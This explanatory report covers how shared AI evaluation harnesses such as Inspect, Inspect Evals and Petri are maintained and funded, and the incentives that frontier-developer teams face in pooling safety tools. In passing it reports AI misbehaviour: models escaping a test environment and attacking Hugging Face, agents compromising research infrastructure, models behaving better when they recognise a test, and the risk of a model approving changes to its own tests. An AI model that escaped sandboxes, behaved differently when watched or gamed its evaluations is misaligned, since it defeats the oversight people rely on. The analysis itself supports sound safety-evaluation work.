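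Suppose a change takes ten hours to write and three to review. If another team writes it, the maintainers save ten of the thirteen hours. If an agent cuts the writing to one hour, the other team saves them only one hour of four, and the maintainers could easily spend that hour explaining the code to the other team. The other team would then help more by describing the fault precisely so the maintainers could direct an agent to fix it.

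Teams still need a shared harness when code takes little effort to write, because two teams that generate their own may get different scores for the same model. But review becomes a larger share of the remaining work. If a developer invites every team and its agents to propose changes without giving the maintainers more time, the review queue could grow without the harness improving.

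## Who maintains shared AI evaluation tools today?

A government institute and a few small non-profits maintain the best-documented shared tools for testing AI models. Frontier developers use some of these tools and have built others, but they publish much less about who maintains the harnesses they use internally.

### Inspect and its maintainers

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its evaluation harness, as open source software in May 2024. In *Case Study*, Allaire (2024) described it as a way to encourage collaboration on AI safety testing, particularly in the public sector. J.J. Allaire, who previously worked on RStudio, a popular statistics program, created Inspect and led its development at the institute.

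A test in Inspect consists of a dataset of questions and target answers, a solver that gets the model's answer, and a scorer that judges it. The parts are separate, so a researcher can replace one and keep the others, for example to try the same hacking challenge with a different agent.

A small choice in one part of an evaluation can change the result. In an example from the UK AI Security Institute, a model must solve a mathematics problem and give its answer on a final line beginning "ANSWER:". The scorer then uses a model to check whether the answer is equivalent to the target, so that "2x+3" can match "3+2x". If the scorer can't find the line, it marks the reply wrong, even if the model solved the problem. People can only tell such a formatting error from a failure to solve the problem by reading the log.

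Inspect works with more than 20 model providers, any of which may change its software. One fix listed by the UK AI Security Institute repairs a fault that appeared with newer versions of OpenAI's programming library. Another stops an agent's commands from bypassing transcript recording. Without it, reviewers could have had an incomplete record of what a model did.

Inspect had more than 50 contributors in late 2024 and more than 240 by June 2026, but a few of them do most of the work. Ecosyste.ms, a service that collects data on open source projects, lists the 15 accounts that had proposed the most changes to Inspect. Together they had proposed 1,316 changes. Two accounts that appear to be Allaire's had proposed 655 of these, or about half, and a third account brings the total to 1,000, or 76 per cent. The snapshot is undated, leaves out everyone below the top 15, and counts a one-line correction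 the same as a major feature. Even so, the pattern resembles that of the mature public projects in which a small core of developers did most of the work.

Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit that now develops Inspect with the UK AI Security Institute. Meridian is the closest equivalent in this field to the stewards that maintain public bodies' shared code, although its founder also wrote much of Inspect. According to the institute's list of Inspect add-ons, the institute maintains most of the sandboxes and a package for cybersecurity tests, while Meridian maintains tools for analysing transcripts, drawing charts and managing large numbers of test runs. Companies such as Hugging Face maintain a few other add-ons.

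Much of this software depends on the same few people. On PyPI, the main public site for Python packages, Allaire's account lists 15 projects, including Inspect, Inspect Evals and parts of Anthropic's Petri. Other people may also be able to publish new versions of these projects, and Ecosyste.ms lists two maintainers for the Inspect package.

Funding also varies widely. According to its job advertisement *Software Engineer*, the UK AI Security Institute has a Core Technology Team whose several smaller teams build Inspect and other tools for all its research. By contrast, an outside contributor to Inspect was raising money one month at a time on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects. Meridian had based two of its packages on that person's work.

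The institute's arrangement is the more useful precedent for a frontier developer, because the institute employs both the tools team and the researchers who depend on that team. There seem to be no public figures for how many of its engineers work on Inspect.

### Five layers of infrastructure

A harness needs a lot of other software around it. In June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the systems it uses for testing AI. *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides these systems into five layers. The last column of the table is an inference about frontier developers.

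| Layer | What it provides | Likely need inside a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | The harness that runs and scores the tests | The same |
| Isolate | Sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier tests | Greater, because it tests unreleased models |
| Connect | A controlled route to model providers, with records and cost limits | Mainly the records, since it runs its own models |
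| Run | Researchers' machines, data and computing power | Probably in place already |
| Scale | Supercomputers that host the largest open-weight models | Probably in place already |

Open-weight models are models that anyone can download and run. The institute needs its own machines to study the largest ones, while a developer already has machines for its own models.

Agent tests need the Isolate layer because the model being tested issues the commands. If the model can write and run code, a badly configured sandbox could give it access to files or networks unrelated to the test. Maintaining a sandbox takes security knowledge that someone who writes question-and-answer tests may not have.

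The institute writes that this supporting work is rarely documented and that each team doing serious evaluation builds it from scratch. That is a good reason to share it. It also means that an OSPO-style office could maintain the harness perfectly and still have tests fail because of a layer another department owns. Inside a developer, the security team might own the sandboxes and the computing team might own the machines, so the harness maintainers would need a way to get faults in either fixed.

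The Playbook includes open source code for some of these systems and only written guidance for others. The institute has promised to keep updating it, which adds to the maintenance work.

### Inspect Evals and its shortage of engineers

A different team maintains Inspect Evals, a collection of tests that run on Inspect. The institute set it up with Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. After the official launch in November 2024, the institute contracted Arcadia Impact to manage the collection.

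*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the repository's first eight months. Researchers usually publish a new test as a paper with some code, and somebody has to rewrite that code to run on Inspect. Arcadia Impact recruited volunteers for five weeks at a time, in groups of 5 to 10 engineers under one project manager. Each volunteer wrote a plan, which the manager and another volunteer reviewed. The volunteers then wrote the code and checked one another's work in pairs.

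Contributors also had to run a leading model on part of the test and come within 5 per cent of the published result. Larger differences were fairly common, often because the original researchers hadn't published all their settings. To save money, contributors often used a random sample that cost no more than $100 to run, or 10 to 20 per cent of the questions.

A small sample can make a correct test look faulty. If a model's true score is 50 per cent and the sample has 100 questions, the result will be more than five percentage points off by chance about 27 per cent of the time. With 400 questions, this happens about 4 per cent of the time. Someone has to investigate each difference and repeat the manual checks whenever the code changes.

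By September 2025 the collection had more than 90 tests. Arcadia Impact had asked the institute to pay for 3.0 full-time equivalent staff for the three months to November, up from 1.5, but got funding for 1.2. The institute's budget was tight, and a new requirement to include 20 per cent value added tax reduced what was left for staff.

Arcadia Impact aimed to give a first response to a user's proposed change within three days and follow-up responses within 24 hours. It also aimed to respond to reported faults within three days, usually with a repair. Based on past data, meeting these targets more than 80 per cent of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering, but Arcadia Impact expected to have fewer than 45.

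The funding proposal doesn't state the period for these hours, but they are probably weekly, because 1.2 people working 37.5 hours a week would work exactly 45 hours. If so, answering users would take 1.8 full-time engineers, not counting the time needed to improve the tests, handle urgent requests or manage the project.

A shortage like this gets worse over time. If 68 hours of work arrived each week and the engineers did 45, the backlog after 13 weeks would be 299 hours, more than six weeks of work for the team. The real backlog could be smaller, since prompt replies require 68 hours a week but some requests can wait or lapse.

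Arcadia Impact asked donors for $50,000 to cover the funding gap while it looked for more funders. With that money, its budget for the three months would be £90,000, enough for about three full-time people. At the same rate, three people would cost £360,000 a year.

The appeal reached its target. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, contributed $10,000 from money he could grant to projects, and the researcher Neel Nanda provided the last $20,000. Both thought a larger funder should take over, and Hobbhahn suggested funding of hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

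Like Amsterdam in the Signalen project, the institute paid for most of the upkeep while others also used the tests. These users included METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Arcadia Impact's proposal doesn't mention payments from either. When the institute cut back its funding, the maintainers had no group of paying users to turn to, so they asked donors.

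### What users found wrong

In June 2025, Arcadia Impact interviewed more than a dozen people who work on evaluations, and in September it received detailed comments from six staff at the institute and two at CAISI. Some tests crashed because of errors in their code. Others failed silently, producing a score even though something had gone wrong. For example, a tool the model needed might have been set up badly, or the model might have found a way to pass without doing the task.

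Users who didn't trust a test had to check it themselves, repeating work that one maintainer could have done once and published. A shared collection should prevent this duplication, but some of it had returned because Arcadia Impact lacked staff.

Changes in outside software also caused problems. Some tests stopped working when a library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, moved to version 4.0.0. Other tests could keep running but behave differently without anyone noticing. To catch this, the maintainers would have to run the test regularly on a fixed model and compare the scores.

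Some tests stop working for reasons programmers can't fix. According to Inspect Evals, the MATH dataset of 12,500 competition problems was no longer available because of a copyright complaint from The Art of Problem Solving. A developer with its own copy would avoid the interruption but would still have to settle the legal question.

Users also wanted to change scorers and sandboxes without editing the source code, and to run tests on hundreds of machines at once. The original researchers had rarely designed their tests for this. Arcadia Impact writes that these researchers have little incentive to do the extra checking, although people may use the tests in high-stakes work such as assessing a model before release.

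These complaints come from an appeal for money, so Arcadia Impact had a reason to stress how much work remained. It also published statements of support, in which institute staff praised the maintainers' responsiveness and one contributor said most reviews took less than 24 hours. The supporters may have had better experiences than other users. But institute staff also reported problems, and the faults resemble those Anthropic found in its internal tests.

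### Why fewer people may change the code

Inspect Evals has become larger and less open to outside programmers.

| Date | Size of the collection | Who could contribute code |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 70+ evaluations | Anyone, subject to review |
| September 2025 | 90+ evaluations | Anyone, subject to review |
| May 2026 | 120+ evaluations containing 200+ tasks | Outsiders could repair existing tests but not add new ones |
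| September 2026 | Not stated | Pre-approved contributors only |

The often-quoted figure of more than 200 evaluations seems to count tasks, and one evaluation can contain several. Inspect's current catalogue also includes tests from another collection, which Meridian maintains, so its total covers more than Inspect Evals.

Inspect Evals' *About the Register* gives two reasons why the project stopped accepting new tests into its code on 8 May 2026. First, dependencies conflicted, since a single package can't easily support one test that needs an old version of a library and another that needs the new version. Second, thorough checks discouraged people from submitting tests, and the maintainers concluded that they couldn't keep up the quality of so many tests in one package.

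Researchers now keep new tests in their own repositories and add them to a register that points users to one exact version of each test. According to Inspect Evals, automated checks confirm that the version exists and that the name isn't already taken. The AI model Claude also reviews the code of significant submissions for security problems such as password theft. Tests no longer have to meet the project's quality guidelines to be accepted.

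The register makes tests easier to share and prevents a change in one from breaking another, but the people who wrote the tests must again maintain them. In September 2025, Arcadia Impact had argued that without Inspect Evals, researchers would have to rely on unmaintained code in separate repositories. New tests are going back into separate repositories, and some of their authors will probably stop maintaining them. Fixing a test's version prevents unexpected changes to its own code, but model providers can still change their interfaces and datasets can still disappear.

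At first, outsiders could still fix tests already in the collection. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* welcomed these fixes and encouraged people to use AI coding agents, provided a human reviewed and tested the code before submitting it. It also asked contributors to write their own replies to maintainers' comments.

By 25 September 2026, Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) had announced a stricter rule: the project would accept changes only from pre-approved contributors. Anyone else can report a fault and upload logs that demonstrate it. The notice doesn't explain why the rule changed.

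The time needed for review is a plausible explanation. Joplin's *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused* gives this reason for a similar restriction on contributions to its note-taking program. The Inspect Evals maintainers may instead have been more concerned about security, since a harmful change to a shared test would reach every organisation that installed it.

Generality Labs, a London non-profit that builds tools for evaluating AI risks, now maintains the collection. Jay Bailey, then head of technology and standards for Inspect Evals, had mentioned a restructuring while Arcadia Impact was still in charge. The release notes don't cover when or why the project moved, who funds it now or how many people work on it, so it is unclear whether the shortage of engineers has ended.

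The project shows signs of steady work. It went from version 0.22.0 to 0.30.0 in 59 days. In September it didn't support Python 3.14, but Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) reports that all but one of the evaluations should run on it.

This history gives reason to doubt that contributions from many teams will keep a shared harness well maintained. Inspect Evals had willing volunteers and well-known users, but its maintainers didn't have time to review the volunteers' work. Managers at a company can require people to finish what they start, which Arcadia Impact couldn't do with volunteers, but somebody would still have to review the work.

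### Why Apollo gave up its own framework

Apollo Research had built its own test harness and run tens of thousands of test questions and tasks through it. In 2024, after a three-month trial, it decided to replace the harness with Inspect. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives an unusually full account of the drawbacks Apollo expected.

Apollo would have less control over the design. Its own harness, for instance, put more emphasis on type safety (catching certain programming errors before the code runs). A general tool might also be more complicated than a specialised one, and new features might take longer because somebody else would set the priorities. Moving the existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs.

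Apollo decided that the benefits outweighed these drawbacks. A common harness would avoid duplicated work and make it easier to exchange tests with partners, which had been painful. Apollo also expected Inspect to gain features that Apollo would need months to build alone, such as secure sandboxes and tools for studying what happens inside a model.

Apollo also switched to Inspect because of the quality of its maintainers. During the trial, Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours, and they added many features the morning after Apollo requested them. Apollo came to believe they would take its needs seriously and maintain the software for at least a few more years. If the institute had given Inspect as little engineering time as Inspect Evals later had, Apollo might well have kept its own harness.

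Suppose that moving to a shared harness takes one engineer six weeks, or 30 working days, and that the old harness needed one day of upkeep a week. The team recovers that time after 30 weeks if the shared harness needs no upkeep from that engineer, or after 60 weeks if it needs half a day a week. A team that expects the shared harness to last only a year would then have good reason to refuse, even if the company as a whole would benefit.

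There is little evidence about what happened afterwards. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute wrote that Apollo builds all its new evaluations on Inspect. The institute has an interest in showing that people use its software, and its statement closely resembles the plan Apollo announced in 2024, so it may not be based on new information. The institute also lists secure sandboxes and tools for looking inside models among the features Apollo cited, although Apollo had described them as features it expected Inspect to add.

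Hobbhahn, Apollo's head, supported Inspect Evals in 2025, which suggests he still thought well of the tools. He wrote that he had seen people move tests to Inspect competently and improve existing ones. His comments don't show how long Apollo's own move took or whether the loss of control caused problems.

METR also relies on Inspect. Mischa Spiegelmock, a member of METR's technical staff, describes Inspect as "absolutely central" to its evaluations. METR has built its own open source platform on top of Inspect and contributes changes that help Inspect run larger tests. An organisation can therefore share the core and still keep some of its own infrastructure.

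### What frontier developers disclose

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that tests models for behaviour such as deceiving users or helping with harmful requests, and explained how it works. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language. One model, the auditor, then plays the user and simulates any tools the scenario needs, while the model under test responds. The auditor can go back and try a different approach. Finally, a third model reads the conversation and scores it.

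Petri started with 111 scenarios. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, it now has more than 170, along with 38 standard measures of behaviour. It runs on Inspect, so a fault in Inspect could affect Petri's results.

Petri also needs upkeep that ordinary software doesn't, because models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and may behave better as a result. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes an attempt to make the scenarios more realistic by rewriting them and adding a filter that prompts the auditor to redo implausible messages. Together, the changes led to a median reduction of 47.3 per cent in the rate at which Claude models showed awareness of being tested.

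For several models, however, the changes also reduced how often they took drastic action without being asked. Anthropic's researchers read the conversations and found that this was probably because some models had missed opportunities that were now less obvious. The lower score was therefore partly a result of the new test. To notice problems like this, people who maintain safety tests need to understand model behaviour as well as programming.

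In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs. It wanted the tool to be independent of any AI developer so that people across the industry would see its results as neutral. Anthropic did not cite a shortage of maintainers. Meridian now develops Petri with a team at the UK AI Security Institute.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, so part of its safety testing now depends on Meridian, an outside non-profit. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say whether it pays Meridian, whether its engineers still contribute, or who would repair an urgent fault shortly before a release. Anthropic could copy the code and fix the fault itself, but it would then have to maintain a separate version or persuade Meridian to accept the change.

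Developers also publish individual tests that others maintain. Inspect Evals includes ten tasks from Google DeepMind's dangerous capability evaluations, which test abilities such as setting up an email account or installing a model. Outsiders can run these tasks, but their inclusion doesn't show which software Google DeepMind uses for its own evaluations.

Information about the internal harnesses is fragmentary. Anthropic's engineers have described central teams that own the core infrastructure, and *Petri 2.0* mentions separate "internal auditing tools", so Petri is not the company's whole set of behavioural tests. Husain (2025), in *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, reports that Anthropic, DeepMind and Grok (xAI's model) have adopted Inspect. This claim comes from Husain's introduction to a guest lecture by Allaire, not from the companies, and "adopted" could mean that one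 team uses Inspect or that the whole company does.

The UK AI Security Institute lists frontier developers among the organisations that had contributed to Inspect by late 2024, but it doesn't name them or describe what they contributed. Developers have good reasons to withhold some tests, but they could publish how many people maintain their harnesses, or how long they usually take to fix a fault, without revealing any test questions. Anthropic gives neither figure in its accounts of Petri and of its internal tests.

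## Why would teams inside a developer share safety tools, or not?

A team gains from a shared safety tool if it takes fewer resources than building its own, and gains more if other teams supply those resources. Managers can prevent free-riding by requiring every team to contribute, but they can also drop that requirement later. At least two frontier developers reorganised safety teams in 2026.

### A tool that ten teams want

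Suppose that at a hypothetical company, a shared evaluation harness takes 6 engineer-years of work a year to maintain, and saves each of ten teams the 1 engineer-year it would otherwise spend annually on its own testing software. The company saves 10 engineer-years and uses 6, for a net saving of 4 engineer-years a year.

If all ten teams split the cost equally, each pays 0.6 and has a net gain of 0.4. A team that funded the harness alone would pay 6 to save 1. If *k* teams split it, each pays 6/*k* and has a net gain of 1 − 6/*k*, which is positive only if more than six teams pay.

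| Teams paying | Each payer's share | Each payer's net gain | Each non-payer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.20 | −0.20 | 1.00, until the payers stop |
| 1 | 6.00 | −5.00 | 1.00, until the payer stops |

A team that leaves a pool of ten raises its own gain from 0.4 to 1, as long as the other nine keep contributing. Teams have the same incentive to leave when nine, eight or seven are contributing. With six, the incentive disappears, because one more departure would end the harness and the departing team would lose the saving too. But those six only break even while the other four teams gain 1 each, so any rise in cost would end the arrangement.

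The teams could also get stuck with nobody paying, since any team that started alone would lose 5.

Real teams would save different amounts. Suppose two teams save 3 each and the other eight save 0.5 each. The total is still 10, but an equal charge of 0.6 now costs eight of the teams more than they save. If each team instead paid 60 per cent of its saving, the first two would pay 1.8 each, the other eight would pay 0.3 each, and everyone would gain. But teams would then have a reason to understate their savings. Charging for each run would avoid that problem, but would give teams a reason to test less.

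### What an executive can change

One executive can order all ten teams to contribute 0.6 of an engineer each, or pay six engineers from the central budget before dividing the rest among the teams. Either method removes free-riding, and no manager has to guess what the other nine will do.

But the harness then depends on one person's decision. If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that a new manager or a budget cut ends the charge, the harness has an 80 per cent chance of lasting one year and a 51 per cent chance of lasting three.

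The odds differ for a pool of ten independent organisations that all start out paying. Each has the same 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year, and no new ones join. The chance that at least six remain is 97 per cent after one year but only 41 per cent after three. The independent pool is safer at first but more fragile later, unless it recruits new members. A company could improve its own odds by copying OS2's six-month notice period, which would at least give the maintainers time to hand over the code.

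An executive's order doesn't help if the company's own benefit is too small. Suppose the harness saves each team 0.5 engineer-years, or 5 in total, but takes 6 engineer-years of work. An executive who counts only engineering time would refuse to fund it. The tests might also prevent harm to the public worth 20 engineer-years, but that benefit doesn't appear in any team's budget.

Developers do suffer some of the harm when their safety tools fail. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, September 2026). An executive setting the budget for sandboxes therefore has reason to count lost training time as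 well as saved engineering time, but that calculation would still leave out the harm to Hugging Face.

### What has happened to safety teams

No frontier developer seems to publish a budget for its safety tools, and even team sizes are rarely published. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team from Google DeepMind to global affairs. The move has raised fears that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. It isn't clear how many of the 90, if any, maintain software.

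Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, also reported that one executive would run both.

Then, at the end of July, OpenAI reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Constantin's article is based on a Financial Times report. An OpenAI spokesperson disputed it, saying the team still exists, with research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, but they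 disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team.

Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job, but that no single team now has a complete view. If the biological and hacking specialists use the same harness, neither group is its obvious owner. This is an inference from the organisation chart, since OpenAI hasn't explained who maintains its tools. The merger could even help if safety staff can more easily get help from the engineers who run research infrastructure.

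OpenAI has made such changes before. In 2023 it promised a safety team called Superalignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but it dissolved the team in 2024. A promise from senior managers evidently doesn't guarantee that a team will last.

OpenAI's September report also shows that managers can quickly move resources towards safety. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the container service it used for training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. Until 6 August, most of the computing power for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

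That is a large commitment, but it came after an incident and lasted less than three weeks. Routine maintenance needs a smaller amount every year, including years without incidents. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. His support could protect a tools budget, but a public warning alone doesn't fund maintenance.

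### Reasons to keep a tool private

Even a team that doesn't have to pay may prefer its own harness. The most common reason is release deadlines. If a team's engineer can make a change in two days but the shared maintainers would take ten, few managers would delay a release by eight days to wait for them. The developer could allow a temporary private copy, provided the team adds its change to the shared version within a month of the release. Teams could also freeze the harness at one version during final testing, so that other people's changes don't alter their scores. The maintainers would then have to warn them about any fault that affects results.

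A team may also have specialised needs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. A team in that position can't wait for nine others to agree on priorities. But it mainly needs control over its tests, which it can write on top of a shared core, as METR does with Inspect. Other teams' long-running models may fail in similar ways, so those teams would benefit from getting the new tests quickly.

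Sharing tools is harder when models are confidential. A developer may tell only a few employees about an unreleased model, and a shared database of results would reveal its existence and its scores. Each team can instead install the same harness in its own environment and keep the logs there. Repairs then take longer, because a maintainer who can't see the logs has to reproduce the fault on another model.

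The harness may also have to run under several sets of security rules. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security research environments after preliminary evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. A harness that worked only in the ordinary environment could not have been used to test Astra there, even though Astra was the model that most needed testing.

Some tests are dangerous to read. For example, the answers in a test about biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon. If the developer restricts the test to a few people, general maintainers could still check its harness using harmless chemistry questions in the same format. These checks would reveal a broken scorer or sandbox but not a mistake in the restricted questions, so at least two specialists with access would need to understand those questions.

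The last objection is that tests lose value once models have trained on them, and wider access creates more ways for the questions to get into training data. Suppose a model can answer 40 per cent of the questions without having seen them, but 30 per cent of the test has leaked and the model has memorised those answers. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4, or 58 per cent.

Leaking a test of honesty can cause a worse error than leaking a test of hacking ability, because the model may learn to behave well only in the leaked scenarios and so look safer than it is. A leaked hacking test makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which may needlessly delay a release.

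A developer can guard against leaks by keeping a second set of questions that the teams training models never see. It can also put a unique string of text in every test file, so that data teams can find and remove copies, and regularly replace old questions. The yearly cost of a shared test suite therefore includes writing new questions as well as making repairs.

Another drawback of sharing is that one fault can stop every team, a risk that a small team might not notice until too late. When OpenAI shut down its container service, the amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new restrictions. With ten private services, though, OpenAI would have had ten systems to inspect and secure. For sandboxes in particular, one well-defended system is probably better.

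### Could coding agents make pooling unnecessary?

If AI coding agents reduced maintenance work enough, a team might not need help from the others. In the ten-team example, the minimum number of contributing teams is the engineer time the harness takes divided by the time it saves each team. If agents cut the time it takes from 6 engineer-years to 0.9, one team could do all the work and still gain 0.1 engineer-years.

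However, agents would also make it cheaper for a team to maintain its own harness, so each team would save less by sharing. If the cost of the shared harness and each team's saving both fell by five sixths, the harness would still need six payers. Agents weaken the case for pooling only if they reduce the cost proportionally more than the saving.

AI agents already do some of the maintainers' work. According to OpenAI's September report, colleagues say agents are very good at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers had fewer visitors in 2026, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical support channel also declined. This is unusually direct evidence about support inside a frontier developer, although fewer questions don't prove that the agents' answers were right.

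In November OpenAI published a second report titled *Research acceleration* (2026), this one subtitled "The jagged frontier". According to the summary in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents completed, without anyone stepping in, 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks.

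OpenAI says the agents' performance is still uneven. In its September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene at least once. In interviews, researchers also criticised the agents' research judgement, according to The Rundown AI. A long repair to a harness would therefore probably still take some of a maintainer's time.

Scientific software is a closer comparison, because small academic teams often write a tool for one paper and then have little time to maintain it. OpenAI, which sells coding agents, argues that these agents can make such software easier to maintain long term. The Decoder describes a project that used agents to rebuild STAR, a program that matches short genetic sequences to their place in a genome. STAR has more than 20,000 lines of code and is no longer actively maintained, though many researchers still depend on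 it.

The team ran both versions on 10,000 short sequences from yeast. The two versions gave the same result in 99.815 per cent of cases for one type of sequence and 99.883 per cent for the other. An AI developer could check a rebuilt harness the same way, by scoring a set of saved answers with the old and new harnesses and having someone examine every difference.

This would only show whether the new harness matches the old one. If the original grader rejected correct answers, a faithful copy would reject them too. The Decoder's headline makes a similar point, that the agents can modernise research software but can't judge whether the science is right.

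A team might still be tempted to build its own harness because agents can write software quickly. Brian Yang of OpenAI described building ChatGPT's advertising product with the company's Codex agents and no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026). The article's title says this took six weeks. Yang's team used several layers of tests, sandboxes and reviews of changes in batches, and encountered sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents. Someone would still need to check a harness built that fast for as long as people relied on its scores.

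### When review becomes scarce

AI agents have increased the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, matching each adopter of an AI tool with a similar programmer from a year earlier. Agents that work alongside a programmer increased lines of code by 741 per cent, proposed changes by 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

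The three economists attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human time. For one stage of production, with equal weights assumed for simplicity, their type of model gives

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *X* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort and *Y* is what comes out. All three start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26 per cent unless people also put in more effort. The estimates don't cover software that companies use only internally, so they are a rough guide to a private harness.

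*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 programmers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of accepted changes per engineer per month within a year. The company came close to the target in the tenth month, and by then each reviewer was handling about twice as many changes as before. Automated review covered more changes than human review within months of the order, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

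The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, and the rate of later fixes stayed flat, which is a point in favour of lighter review. But people can only undo faults they notice, and an evaluation harness can produce wrong scores for months without crashing. The company also encouraged AI use and did not limit spending on it, so He and colleagues regard the gains as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

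The gains were largest in code repositories created since 2022 and barely appeared in older ones. Inspect dates from 2024, so tools like it would be among the repositories with larger gains for now. Agents may also make code harder to maintain as it ages. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) cites an earlier analysis that linked their use to more complex code. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one programmer warns that individual speed "can slow down the entire project team", because other people have to review and maintain the result.

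To include this effect in the ten-team example, suppose that 4 of the 6 engineer-years go into writing and repairing code, 2 go into reviewing changes and checking scores, and each team still saves 1 engineer-year.

| Assumption | Writing | Review | Total | Payers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 4.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 6 |
| Agents cut writing by 90% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Agents cut writing by 90%, but review doubles | 0.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5 |
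| Agents cut both by 90% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |

If the amount of review doubles, the harness needs almost as many teams to support it as before. A single team can support it alone only if agents also take over most of the review. Agents already do some review, and in another project that The Decoder describes, two agents took turns as programmer and reviewer. But a developer has good reason not to let a model approve changes to the tests that the model or its successor must pass, particularly after the July incident at OpenAI.

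A developer could probably afford human reviewers. In October 2026 the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, more than Inspect Evals would have needed for three full-time staff. OpenAI's costs are presumably below list price.

Researchers may prefer to spend money on AI agents rather than staff. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. A team that made that trade would have fewer people to check a larger amount of code.

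If review becomes the scarce input, a developer should ask its teams for reviewers rather than code. The ten teams could cover the 4 engineer-years of review by each lending someone for two days a week, or by jointly paying for four full-time reviewers.

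## Can the office that maintains the tools also review the models?

One office could maintain the tools and review the models, but the developer would then need someone else to check the tests. An OSPO depends on teams wanting its help, while an internal safety review unit may have to tell those teams they can't release a model.

### Helping teams and stopping them

The difference is one of degree. An OSPO can refuse to let a team publish code, and reviewers often help to fix what they object to. But a licence problem may take only days to fix, while evidence that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks might delay its release for months. A team therefore has much more reason to keep quiet about such evidence.

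Suppose an engineer suspects that a sandbox has let a model see the answers to a test. Reporting the fault to the sandbox's maintainers brings help, but it may also delay the model's release if they advise on that too. The engineer may then be tempted to patch a private copy and tell nobody. The TODO Group's warning about offices that engineers see as the "police" would apply even more strongly to an office that could stop a launch.

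Separate offices have a different weakness, because the maintainers may hear about a fault and never tell the reviewers. Suppose, using invented figures, that engineers would report 90 per cent of faults to a tools office but only 60 per cent to an office that also reviews models. The reviewers would then learn more under separation only if the tools office passed on more than two thirds of what it heard. A developer with two offices therefore needs a rule about this. The rule could require the maintainers to pass on every fault that might have changed a score used in a release decision, without naming whoever reported it.

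The two jobs also suit different reporting lines. A tools office can sensibly report to the head of research, who controls the engineers and machines it needs. A review unit under the same executive would be asking that person to delay their own project. Internal auditors avoid this problem by reporting directly to the board, as Gomez and colleagues explain in their paper on auditing at frontier developers.

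### Who reviews models now

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which are policies for handling models with dangerous abilities. The table covers versions from 2025, and the companies revise these documents often.

| Developer and framework | Who reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff | Company leadership, though the board can reverse a decision |
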